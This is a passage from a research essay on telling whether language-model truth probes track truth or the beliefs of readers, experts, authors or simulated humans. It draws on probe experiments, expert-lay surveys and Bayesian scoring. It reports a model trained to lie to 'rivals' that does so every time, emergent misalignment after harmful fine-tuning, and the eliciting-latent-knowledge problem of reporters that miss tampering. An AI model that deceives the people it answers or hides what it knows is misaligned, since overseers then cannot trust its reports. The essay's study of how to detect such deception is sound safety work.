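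This is the clearest published case of a truth probe that does not track a specified community's beliefs. It also suggests that the model encodes those beliefs in another direction, but this evidence is weaker than the 95.2% makes it look. The instructions specified superseded theories and mainstream misconceptions for the era-believed statements, and invented events, plain errors and myths already debunked at the time for the era-false ones. A probe could tell the two sets apart by subject matter, or by whether anyone has ever seriously held the claim. For example, a model could recognize a sentence about the luminiferous aether as old science without estimating what Darwin thought.

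The result also doesn't rule out present-day communities. The truth labels were based on modern consensus, so the truth probe could equally be tracking what a well-read person believes in 2026.

Sturgeon and colleagues found a much larger shift when they trained models on harmful material instead of a persona. Training on a narrow set of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly in many unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In Llama 3.3 70B, this training moved false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible by 0.28 on the scale from false to true. It also rotated the truth direction, which ended up with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 to the original. Testers therefore can't assume that a direction they identified in one version of a model tracks the same thing after further training.

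### Laypeople and experts

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction for expertise in the activations of three small models. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Pushing the activations along this direction made the models' answers to professional questions harder to read, and pushing the other way made them simpler. Pushing also changed decisions about job applicants. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of applicants without this intervention, 74.6% when pushed towards expertise and 24.8% when pushed away from it.

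However, the direction encodes how competent someone seems, not what a competent person would believe. In the notation f(h, i, q), the direction helps to describe h, whereas the candidate is the value of f. A model needs a description like this to predict an expert's answers, but it could use the description only to choose its vocabulary. To test whether the two are connected, one could steer the model along the expertise direction while it reads "Antibiotics cure colds" and check whether the value of any truth-like feature changes.

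A model may also represent experts differently from how a tester defines them. When Fuentes and Mueller changed only the race or income that a user mentioned, the expertise score changed, and the pattern varied between models. In Gemma-2-2B, users who called themselves White or Black scored higher than those who called themselves Hispanic or Asian. If a tester defines an expert by a medical licence but the model's representation depends partly on demographics, a feature that tracks the model's version of an expert could match licensed doctors' answers poorly.

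The evidence on whether models represent laypeople's beliefs comes from the models' outputs. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reran three published experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, with language models in place of the participants. Each simulated participant was a fresh session with no memory of the others, so a model couldn't adjust its answers in one condition to fit those in another. The reruns produced nearly 10,000 decisions.

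Law textbooks say that whether someone was negligent depends more on the costs and benefits of taking care than on what other people usually do. Ordinary people give more weight to what others usually do, and so did the models. The models also judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair, and in this they were closer to ordinary consumers than to elite legal professionals. They reproduced which factors matter to people better than how much each one matters, exaggerating some effects and understating others.

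Models can also recite the textbook rule, so they can produce the professional answer too. Their answers alone can't show whether their activations contain both views at once. This case may also fail to separate lay belief from truth, because on one view of the law, a reasonable act is whatever ordinary people consider reasonable, which would make the lay answer correct.

A model may answer factual questions too accurately to imitate a layperson well. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai asked models to simulate crowds of people estimating general-knowledge quantities. With some of the more advanced models, the simulated people were far more accurate than real ones. If the activations have the same bias, a feature that represents the typical reader's beliefs will match the truth more closely than those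 beliefs actually do. A tester who compares the feature with survey answers could then wrongly conclude that it doesn't track the typical reader.

### The author and the idealized human

Research on authors has mostly examined how much models trust a source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned models on definitions that carried one of two meaningless tags. One tag marked definitions that agreed with the rest of the training data, and the other marked definitions that did not. In later training on new definitions, the models learned more from those with the reliable tag. A model can therefore learn to weigh statements by their source's record. It could do this without estimating what the source believes, because it doesn't need to distinguish mistaken sources from lying ones.

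A related question is whether a truth probe's score for a sentence depends on what the author said earlier in the text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem et al., 2024) examined how a sentence affects the probe's score for the next one. One of its texts calls the picture description "Four children are playing in some water" either correct or incorrect, then says that the children are wet. The score for "the children are wet" should depend on which of the two the author wrote if the probe tracks what is true according to the author, but not if it tracks the model's own estimate of whether the children are in the water.

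In models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the probes responded to preceding sentences, including ones that had no bearing on the statement. The kind of error varied with the layer, the model and the data, so the experiment doesn't give a single answer about authors. Schouten and colleagues avoided texts that mention particular people, to reduce the risk of picking up those people's beliefs. They acknowledge that a model's beliefs are difficult to separate from commonly held ones.

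There are no measured answers from an idealized human on which to train a probe. But a feature that tracked this human's beliefs couldn't contain the result of a calculation the model hasn't done. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes on arithmetic. At a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, correct and incorrect equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", formed separate groups. With two or three operations, the groups increasingly overlapped.

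Larger models can do longer calculations, but they still have a limit. For example, no existing model can work out the 10³⁰th digit of π while reading the statement about it, so a feature that tracks the idealized human would have to stay near 0.5 on that statement.

### A few such features, or very many

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns's view that few people's opinions would be useful to a model. They argue that to predict internet text, a model needs features for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and for different superstitions. They also point out that models can represent many features. A model can store more features than its activations have dimensions, because directions that are nearly at right angles interfere very little.

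Neither side has counted how many people's beliefs a model represents, and the experiments so far don't settle the question. Experiments with Alice, Nora and Noor show that a prompt can introduce a person whose beliefs a model may then represent. Burns had in mind prompts that introduce nobody, and the experiments don't show how many people's beliefs a model represents in that case.

The stories about characters like Noor suggest that both sides could be right. Each probe had to work across many stories with different characters, so it must have been reading the belief of whoever the main character was, not a direction reserved for Noor. A model might similarly have one direction for truth and another for the beliefs of whichever person is relevant. There would then be few directions, as Burns claims, but they could represent the beliefs of a great many people, as Farquhar and colleagues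 claim. The tester would still have to work out whose beliefs the second direction represents when a text mentions no one.

If there is a separate direction for each group and celebrity, finding them all is a bigger problem than the number of bits needed to single one out, which is only 20 for a million features. Burns's procedure finds features one at a time, so it would need a million rounds, and it would still miss any feature that the texts in the search don't bring out.

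### Standing features and prompted ones

A model may compute a feature whenever it reads a statement (a standing feature) or only when something in the text makes it relevant (a prompted feature). A tester whose texts never mention Alice can rule her out as a candidate. The typical reader, the expert and the text's author are harder to rule out, because their views could help predict almost any text.

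The lean toward an era's beliefs in Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probe seems to come from the persona prompt. Without a persona, the probe gave almost the same scores to false statements that people of the era believed and false statements that they rejected. The scores separated only after the model took on the persona. The separate direction for the era's beliefs would count as standing, rather than prompted, if a probe could still read it from statements given without a persona, once the two kinds of false statement were matched in style and subject.

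Models may not represent even truth as a single feature. Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and another on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, while different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. At some layers, the probe for bare statements became much less accurate once the prompt included the question. The models may assess truth differently when they are asked about a statement than when they only read it, or each probe may have found something different that correlates with truth. The tests covered only small models, of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

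An instruction in the prompt can also change how well a search does on common misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues ran their search on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit popular errors from models. With an ordinary prompt, the classifiers it found for Chinchilla were poor. They improved when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith, who researches each answer and avoids common myths, and also when it kept the instructions but left out the professor, so the speaker's identity was not essential.

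The ordinary prompt may bring out popular belief, while the instructions bring out a better-informed view. Alternatively, the instructions may just make truth easier to find. A natural way to test a truth feature is to introduce the same statement with different speakers. But if the feature's value changes, this may show only that it depends on the prompt, not whose beliefs it tracked before the prompt changed.

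### What a search finds first

When texts contain several features, a search tends to return the most salient one, roughly the one that makes the largest difference to the activations. Canavan and colleagues measured this using school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, one of which they marked at random. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with the marked solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. A character's agreement therefore reduced accuracy more than superficial features of the text did, but the experiment doesn't show that the model represents that character's belief.

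Political leaning was an even stronger distraction. The test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness. When it asked about correctness, nearly all the methods' answers still did, and the exceptions were methods that combined many simple probes.

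One of the methods that failed had learned from correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Those labels rule out very few candidates, because liberals, conservatives, the expert, the typical reader and the Guatemalan informants all agree that 7 is larger than 5.

The features that a search finds depend on the texts used, because salience does too. A feature for the Guatemalan town's beliefs could be too faint to find in statements about film stars and federal budgets, but obvious in statements about which diseases are contagious. Before ruling out the town, a tester should repeat the search on statements about disease, with and without a mention of the town. If the feature appears only with the mention, the mention probably prompted it, and the feature is unlikely to explain a truth-like feature found in texts that never refer to Guatemala.

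## Building questions that separate the candidates, and scoring them

Once a tester knows which candidates a model represents, the next job is to find statements on which those candidates give different answers and see whose answers each feature matches. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidates, specifying the person and the information for each.
2. Write down how each candidate would answer every question, using survey data where they exist.
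3. Keep the questions on which at least two candidates disagree.
4. Obtain a trusted label for each of these questions, meaning an answer that the tester is prepared to treat as correct.
5. Compare every feature with the labels, and calculate how strongly the result favors one candidate over another.

The tester has to settle each candidate's answers before seeing the feature's values, because some candidates' answers are easy to adjust to fit. For example, a tester who has already seen the values can always decide that an idealized human would have agreed with them.

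It helps to split the community candidate into a lay consensus and a specialist consensus. The other candidates are the typical reader, the text's author, the relevant expert, the idealized human and truth, which makes seven candidates and 21 pairs. If the reader, the lay consensus and the author are wrong about a question and the other four candidates are right, the question separates 12 of the pairs. It does not, for example, separate the typical reader from the lay consensus, or the expert from the truth.

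A tester should also set aside some questions on which all seven candidates agree. They would all mark "Measles is contagious" true, for example, so such questions show which end of a direction means "true" and roughly how reliably a feature matches its candidate, whichever one that is.

### Where expert-lay questions come from

Relevant experts and typical non-experts answer an expert-lay question differently. Surveys that ask both groups about the same topics already provide the answers. Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015) compares 2,002 American adults with 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Sapienza and Zingales's *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013) compares a panel of 41 leading economists with samples of roughly 1,000 American households. Across 19 policy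 statements, the share who agreed differed between the two groups by an average of 35 percentage points. The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* repeated the comparison with ten newer statements and found an average gap of 25 points, but it surveyed only 100 members of the public.

| Statement (shortened) | Experts who agree | Public who agree |
|---|---|---|
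| Genetically modified food is safe to eat. | 88% | 37% |
| Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat. | 68% | 28% |
| Humans have evolved over time. | 98% | 65% |
| It is hard to predict stock prices. | 100% | 55% |
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel standards for cars. | 93% | 23% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment. | 11% | 76% |
| A ban on price gouging by large companies would serve the US economy well. | 7% | 80% |

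The lay consensus and the specialist consensus can agree even when the gap between the two groups is wide. The gap is 33 points on evolution and 45 on stock prices, but in both cases most of the public gives the experts' answer, so neither statement can separate the two candidates. The statements about food are more useful because the two majorities are on opposite sides. However, the scientists came from every discipline, so their majority view isn't necessarily that of the relevant experts, such as those who study pesticides.

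Many entries in collections of misconceptions are not errors that most people make, so these collections are a poorer source of questions than they appear. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Humans scored 94% on the set, so the typical reader gets most of the questions right.

A list of 50 popular psychology myths, such as "We only use 10% of our brains" and "Handwriting reveals our personality traits", works better because a tester wants questions that many people get wrong and the model mostly gets right. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) cites results for psychology students, who believed 63% of the myths by one measure and 51% by another, and an earlier survey of 829 people, who believed 43%. Koopman and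 Zuccon tested four language models, which called between 8% and 24% of the myths true.

However, all 50 statements are labeled false, so a feature that marks every statement false would get a perfect score. The tester needs to add true statements that most laypeople reject, such as the statement that Social Security is among the two biggest areas of the US budget.

The hardest expert-lay questions come from GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right, even though they could search the web freely and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized in hindsight.

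Most testing now uses GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert checkers generally got right and most non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the 65% expert and 34% non-expert accuracy alongside this subset, but those figures come from the larger set it was selected from, so the gap on the subset should be wider.

Someone who accepts a myth has a definite wrong belief, but a non-expert who reads a GPQA question about the lifetimes of quantum states usually has no belief about the answer. Non-experts score 34% on GPQA, which is what someone would get by knowing 12% of the answers and guessing the rest with a 25% chance of being right. A feature that tracks non-experts should therefore give each of the four options a value near 0.25.

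The best models now get nearly all the Diamond questions right. GPT-4 scored 39% when the subset came out, and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026), and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes it as "clearly saturated". That makes GPQA a poor measure of progress but a better source of questions here, since a feature can't match the truth on a question the model can't answer. Llama 3.3 70B, which Sturgeon and colleagues used in their experiments with historical personas, scored 50% in Vals AI's tests, so even a feature that tracked its beliefs perfectly would miss many of the labels.

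Published scores may also overstate what a model knows while it reads a statement, which is when a tester measures the feature. Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.9% with extended thinking on and 79.6% with it off. Even with it off, the model used about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per question. A tester should check which questions the model can answer without writing out its reasoning.

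### Gaps that come from wording, values or distrust

Two groups can answer differently without differing in what they know. On evolution, much of the gap between the public and scientists depends on the format of the question. Pew Research Center (2019) randomly assigned Americans to one of two versions. The first asked about God only after people had said whether humans had evolved, and 31% said that humans had always existed in their present form. The second immediately offered an answer in which God guided evolution, and only 18% chose the creationist answer. The comparison with scientists used the first version. If the scientists' answers stayed the same, the second version would cut the gap from 33 points to about 18.

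The US National Science Board reports a similar experiment from 2012. Adding "according to the theory of evolution" to a question raised the share of correct answers from 48% to 72%. Many people evidently knew what the theory claims but didn't accept it. Giving them a biology textbook might not change their answers, so the original question is a poor test of whether a feature tracks someone less informed.

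Experts and laypeople can also read the same sentence as making different claims. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees one-sentence findings, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Participants rated how widely each finding applied, from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people). For unqualified sentences like this one, laypeople's ratings were 0.32 points higher than psychologists' and 0.48 higher than biomedical researchers'.

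The two chatbots in the study, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave even higher ratings than laypeople. A feature that marks a sweeping claim true may be tracking lay belief, or the model may just be reading the claim broadly. Safer statements would specify who they cover and how large the effect is.

Sometimes the two groups read different wording. The online appendix to Sapienza and Zingales' *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans* shows that the public saw simplified versions of the statements. The economists' statement on school vouchers specified whose money it was and which schools would accept it, while the public's version mentioned only government money spent on education. A tester should give both groups, and the model, identical wording.

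Different groups can read the same wording differently. Among the economists, 92% agreed that the 2009 US stimulus package had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, the figures were 46% and 43%. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists respond to the literal claim, while the public responds to both statements as if the question were whether the stimulus was worthwhile.

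Distrust explains part of the disagreement about carbon taxes. Telling people that nearly all economic experts favored the tax raised their agreement only from 23% to 26%. The researchers then asked those who preferred fuel standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset the cost by lowering their other taxes. Only 17% would, and 51% of the rest said they didn't trust the government to do it. These people may well accept the economists' reasoning about a tax whose revenue goes back to the public, but they are judging the tax they expect to get.

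For any question where experts and laypeople disagree, telling a new lay sample what experts think is an easy way to check whether missing information explains the gap. If the answers barely move, it probably doesn't, though people may also just not believe the experts. On stock prices, agreement with the experts fell from 55% to 42%.

Questions of value have no label. In the survey of scientists, 89% favored the use of animals in research, compared with 47% of the public, but no fact about animals settles whether someone should favor it. The statement on price gouging is partly a question of value. Economists may know what a ban would do to supplies, but whether it would "serve the economy well" also depends on how much it matters that bottled water is cheap after a hurricane.

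### When the laypeople are right

The list of 50 psychology myths includes the statement "During an emergency, having more people present increases the chance that someone will help." Many psychologists would call this false because decades of bystander research concluded that a person is less likely to step in when others are present. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more bystanders were present.

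The two findings are compatible. Suppose a lone bystander has a 60% chance of helping, while each person in a crowd of ten has a 25% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of the ten helps is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. So the supposed myth appears to be true, at least for public conflicts. A tester who labels it false will penalize a truth feature that correctly marks it as true.

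People also reject many statements that experts call common myths. According to *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), only 15.2% of participants agreed that autistic people have no empathy. Participants had an error rate of 36.2% on the study's myths about autism, compared with 41.6% for GPT-4, the best model tested. On such questions, a feature that tracks the model's own beliefs could look less informed than one that tracks the typical reader's. It is therefore worth measuring what laypeople think about each statement, and what the model can answer, before treating a published list of myths as a set of lay errors.

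### Putting each claim in two texts

An expert-lay question can't show whether a feature tracks the reader or the author if the two believe the same thing. To separate them, the tester can place each claim in two texts, one by an expert and one by a layperson. For example, the claim "Handwriting reveals our personality traits" might appear in an article by a psychologist who studies personality tests and in a blog post by someone who analyzes handwriting as a hobby. The candidates then predict different patterns:

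| Candidate | In the psychologist's text | In the hobbyist's text |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reader | True | True |
| Text author | False | True |
| Relevant expert | False | False |
| Truth | False | False |

If the feature's value changes with the author, the feature may be tracking the author's beliefs. If the value stays high in both texts, it fits the typical reader's beliefs, and if it stays low in both, it fits the expert's beliefs or the truth.

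If the hobbyist asserts the claim and the psychologist denies it, a feature that registers only what the text asserts will produce the same pattern as one that tracks the author's beliefs. So the claim should appear in a neutral position, such as an item in a quiz at the end, and the rest of the text should make the author's view easy to infer. The text also shouldn't argue for or against the claim, because a typical reader persuaded by the psychologist would no longer hold the typical belief. The set should include true claims that the hobbyist would reject. Otherwise, a feature that just gives lower values to academic prose would look like one that tracks the author.

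The closest published design seems to be from Sturgeon and colleagues. Their statements for historical personas include true ones that people of the era rejected and false ones that they accepted. Replacing the personas with expert and lay authors would give the test described here.

### From labels to odds

Suppose that truth and the typical reader disagree about a question, and that 5% of labels are wrong. A feature that tracks truth agrees with the label whenever the label is right, which is 95% of the time. A feature that tracks the reader gives the opposite answer to the truth, so it agrees with the label only when the label is wrong, 5% of the time. If the tester finds that the feature does agree with the label, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds in favor of truth by

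0.95 / 0.05 = 19

Three such agreements multiply the odds by 19³, or 6,859. If the tester initially thought the two candidates equally likely, the odds favor truth by 6,859 to 1. If the tester initially thought the reader ten times as likely as truth, the odds still favor truth by about 686 to 1. A disagreement divides the odds by 19, so it cancels one agreement.

This calculation assumes that the feature always gives its candidate's answer. In practice, the model may not know the truth or may misjudge what readers believe, and the probe may read the feature badly. Suppose the feature matches its candidate only 80% of the time. If it tracks truth, it agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

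0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

If the feature tracks the reader, the probability is 0.23. Each agreement now multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each disagreement divides them by the same factor. Only the lead of agreements over disagreements matters, and a lead of six takes the odds to about 1,400 to 1. If the feature tracks truth, each label adds 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 to the lead on average, so the tester should expect to need about 11 labels to reach 1,000 to 1.

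That is an average. The odds reach 1,000 to 1 about half the time with exactly 11 labels and 93% of the time with 20.

Careful labeling can save a great deal of work. Experts who checked GPQA's questions before any were filtered out agreed with the question writers 74% of the time, after discounting mistakes the experts recognized as their own, so up to 26% of those questions may be faulty. The table shows how error rates of 5% and 26% would affect a test that uses true-false statements.

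| Wrong labels | Feature matches its candidate | Each agreement multiplies the odds by | Labels expected for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 19 | 3 |
| 5% | 80% | 3.3 | 11 |
| 26% | 100% | 2.8 | 14 |
| 26% | 80% | 1.8 | 41 |

A GPQA question in its original four-option form also gives weaker evidence than a question about a popular myth, because a guesser will sometimes pick the right option. With 5% label error and a feature that always matches its candidate, the option the feature ranks highest agrees with the label 95% of the time if the feature tracks truth and 25% of the time if it tracks a guesser. So each agreement multiplies the odds in favor of truth by 3.8, compared with 19 for a popular myth.

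The 80% figure is an assumption, but the tester can estimate the actual figure from the questions on which all the candidates agree. A feature that gets 85% of those right matches its candidate about 85% of the time, whichever candidate that is. The estimate will probably be too high for questions that separate experts from laypeople, since questions that everyone answers correctly are usually easier for the model too.

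### Which candidates survive

Suppose a feature agrees with the labels on three popular myths, each from a text whose writer believes it. Suppose also that labels are wrong 5% of the time and that the feature always matches the candidate whose beliefs it tracks.

| Candidate | Chance of agreeing with each label | Odds of truth over this candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reader | 5% | 6,859 to 1 |
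| Lay consensus | 5% | 6,859 to 1 |
| Text author | 5% | 6,859 to 1 |
| Relevant expert | 95% | 1 to 1 |
| Specialist consensus | 95% | 1 to 1 |
| Idealized human | 95% | 1 to 1 |

The typical reader, the lay consensus and the text's author are no longer candidates. Only the lay-written texts are evidence against the author, because an expert author would also have agreed with the labels.

The labels record what experts concluded, so the relevant expert, the specialist consensus and the idealized human all predict them exactly as well as truth does. Each agreement multiplies the odds between any two of these candidates by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would leave the odds unchanged.

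Burns estimated that picking out the right feature would take one to three bits. If the seven candidates start out equally likely, cutting them to four provides log₂(7/4), or about 0.8 bits. Singling out truth from those four would take two more bits, which no number of labels of this kind can provide.

### Identifying a feature by its lay answers

When a feature disagrees with the labels, the tester learns that it doesn't track truth, but not what it tracks instead. Survey data can show that, even if the tester doesn't know which answers are correct. If a feature's answers repeatedly match laypeople's, including answers that experts reject, it probably tracks what laypeople believe.

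The National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020) is a good source of data on lay answers. It lists the percentage of Americans who answered each science question correctly in surveys from 1985 to 2018. In 2018, 86% knew that the center of the Earth is very hot, and the share had been between 78% and 86% in every survey since 1988. A feature that tracks the public's average belief should be near 0.86 on that statement and lower on statements that divide people more evenly.

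Some questions that can't test whether a feature tracks truth can still help separate the candidates. For example, whether scientists should use animals in research has no true-or-false label, but the survey shows that the public is split and that scientists are strongly in favor. A feature's values on many such statements can therefore show which group's views it resembles.

Changes in wording provide another test. Adding "according to the theory of evolution" to a statement about human origins should barely change a truth feature, since the statement is true either way. But the addition raised the share of Americans who answered correctly by 24 points, so a feature that tracks their beliefs should rise too.

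Legal judgments can be tested in a similar way. In one experiment, which Arbel repeated with models, people judged that a lie about the basic nature of a deal undermines consent more than a lie about some other fact, even when they considered the other fact more important to the person deceived. A tester could describe both lies to a model and check which one gives "She consented" the higher value, without deciding what the law on consent ought to be.

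A feature that matches lay answers may be tracking how often people repeat a claim rather than what they believe, since popular beliefs are often repeated. To distinguish the two, the tester should include errors that people make in surveys but seldom write down. For instance, many Americans overestimate foreign aid's share of the federal budget, but few write down how they think federal programs rank by spending.

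Identifying one feature also makes the others easier to identify. If a search returns three truth-like features and survey data show that one tracks the typical reader, only two remain to explain. The tester can also use the identified feature to measure how accurately the model estimates lay beliefs, and replace the assumed 80% with that figure.

### Signs that a score is misleading

A feature may mix two candidates. Suppose its value is 70% truth and 30% lay belief. It will be 0.3 for a false statement that laypeople believe and 0.7 for a true statement that they reject. If the tester rounds these values to false and true, the feature matches every correct label. The odds then favor truth by thousands to one, even though 30% of the feature is lay belief.

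Such a mixture should produce intermediate values on exactly the questions where experts and laypeople disagree, but intermediate values can have other causes. In the persona experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, false beliefs of the persona's era scored 0.43 in Llama 3.3 70B after fine-tuning, on a scale from false (0) to true (1). These beliefs had already scored about 0.38 before the model learned the persona, so the 0.43 does not by itself show a nearly even mixture of truth and the persona's beliefs. To avoid this confusion, testers can compare popular errors with false statements on the same subject that nobody believes.

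A feature can also track one candidate on some subjects and another candidate on others. For example, a feature that tracks the doctor with the health column could agree with every label about medicine and no label about film stars. Agreement should therefore be scored separately for each subject, because an overall rate of 50% would hide this pattern.

Another common mistake is to count one question many times. If a tester writes five versions of the handwriting claim and puts each in two texts, the feature produces ten results. If the tester treats these as independent, ten agreements would multiply the odds by 19¹⁰, or about six trillion. But if the label is wrong for one version, it is wrong for all of them, so together they can't multiply the odds by more than 19. Rewording helps to average out noise in the feature, but it doesn't make the label more certain.

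If a statement's label is wrong, so is its negation's. Errors on different questions can also be related. The economists' answers on price gouging and on whether corporate market power drives inflation both depend on how they think firms set prices, so if they are wrong about one, they are more likely to be wrong about the other. A tester should be suspicious of an unusually high score that rests on a few topics or on one panel's labels.

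Finally, the probe may respond to topic or style. Myths tend to be short and sweeping, while accurate statements often contain numbers and qualifications. A probe that detects this could match the labels on a whole list of misconceptions. Checking each statement against its negation doesn't rule this out, because a probe can combine a claim's style with whether the text affirms or denies it. Some CCS probes similarly combined the word "Banana" with the verdict on a film.

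*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) provides two good checks. The first uses statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned to be true or false. Commonly used probes often classified these statements confidently. The second uses the opening words of a sentence, such as "The city of", which make no claim. Some probes gave confident values to these too. A probe that fails either check is measuring something other than whether the statement is true or whether anyone believes it.

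A third check is to swap the styles. The tester can rewrite "We only use 10% of our brains" as a careful sentence from a neuroscience textbook, with a percentage range and a named brain region, and rewrite an accurate finding as a slogan. If the feature's values follow the style, its agreement with the original labels is not evidence of whose beliefs it tracks.

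## Why the best-informed simulator stays tied with truth

The relevant expert, the specialist consensus and the idealized human survived the test on popular myths because experts had supplied its labels. The obvious remedy is to get labels from someone better informed. That does rule out more candidates, but it always leaves one that fits the labels at least as well as truth does:

1. Every trusted label comes from some procedure. For example, a doctor examines a patient, or a panel of economists votes.
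2. One candidate is whatever that procedure would conclude. A feature that tracks this candidate is a simulator of the procedure, and it predicts every label, including the wrong ones.
3. A feature that tracks truth predicts only the correct labels. At best it ties with the simulator, and it does worse wherever the procedure errs.
4. A better procedure changes some of the labels. The changes count against a simulator of the old procedure but not against a simulator of the new one.

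Suppose a doctor decides from symptoms alone whether each of 1,000 infections is bacterial, and gets 900 right. A blood test would correct 90 of her 100 mistakes and introduce no new ones. The table shows how many labels each candidate matches, assuming each feature tracks its candidate perfectly.

| Source of the labels | Truth | Simulator of the doctor without the test | Simulator of the doctor with the test |
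|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor without the test | 900 | 1,000 | 910 |
| Doctor with the test | 990 | 910 | 1,000 |

Truth matched 100 fewer labels than the simulator of the doctor without the test. With the better labels, it matches 80 more than that simulator, but still ten fewer than the simulator of the doctor with the test. If another test corrected the last ten mistakes, truth would match as many labels as a simulator of the doctor with both tests, and none of the corrected labels could distinguish the two.

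Truth and the simulator of a procedure give different answers only on questions the procedure would get wrong. If the tester labels those questions with the same procedure, the labels will match the simulator's answers, and if the tester leaves them out, the remaining labels will fit both equally well.

The argument shows that a rival hypothesis always exists, but that alone is not worrying. For example, the labels would also fit a reporter that answers correctly until 2030 and then says "banana" to everything. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because they expect realistic training methods to avoid them. They take the human simulator more seriously because a human produced the labels, so simulating that human is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". A model can simulate a procedure only if it can predict the procedure's verdicts, and a model trained on human text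 gets a lot of practice at predicting human verdicts.

### A tie made on purpose

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) creates a tie in a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then someone asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. The truth and the prescribed answer are therefore the same for allies, so a probe trained only on allies gets labels that fit both.

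One of the models, Gemma-2-9B, had learned through rewards to lie to rivals, and it lied to them in every test. Jayabahu trained a probe on the model's conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. The probe's score was the chance that it gives a higher value to a random case where the bit is 1 than to a random case where the bit is 0. Guessing would score 0.5, but the probe scored 0.006, so it ranked the cases almost exactly backwards. Its values followed the prescribed answer, which in these tests was also the answer the model gave.

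A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000. The true bit was therefore still available in the activations. This probe had about twice as many training examples, so the new kind of label may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it rather than something the model had worked out.

The tied labels didn't always produce a probe that followed the prescribed answer. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probes trained on their conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. In another test, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained with the same instruction wording as the test and the other with different wording. Both were right about every ally in the test, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rivals.

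Jayabahu could break the tie because the experiment's design fixed the bit, so Jayabahu knew the correct label for each rival. A tester whose labels come from experts has no record of which questions those experts get wrong.

### Better labels and the simulators that survive them

Christiano and colleagues work through a series of better labeling procedures for the diamond vault. They treat the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a bad reporter that would do just as well in training.

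The builder first proposes having an observer label easy cases, but a simulator of the observer fits those labels. The builder then takes the labels from the operator, who knows about the tampering. This rules out the simulator of the observer, because the observer misses the tampering.

However, the observer would have understood the operator's plan if someone had explained it. A reporter could therefore check the footage and the action list for each of the hundred software flaws that a person might think of, and find the one the operator used. This reporter makes the best inference it can using human concepts, rather than copying any real observer. Its answers differ from the operator's labels only when the predictor has missed the tampering. In those cases the direct translator is wrong too, so the labels don't favor the direct translator over this reporter.

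The surviving reporter fails when an attack relies on something no human understands. For instance, a harmless-looking series of actions might corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that nobody has discovered. The predictor could have learned about this property from data, and the direct translator would then report the tampering.

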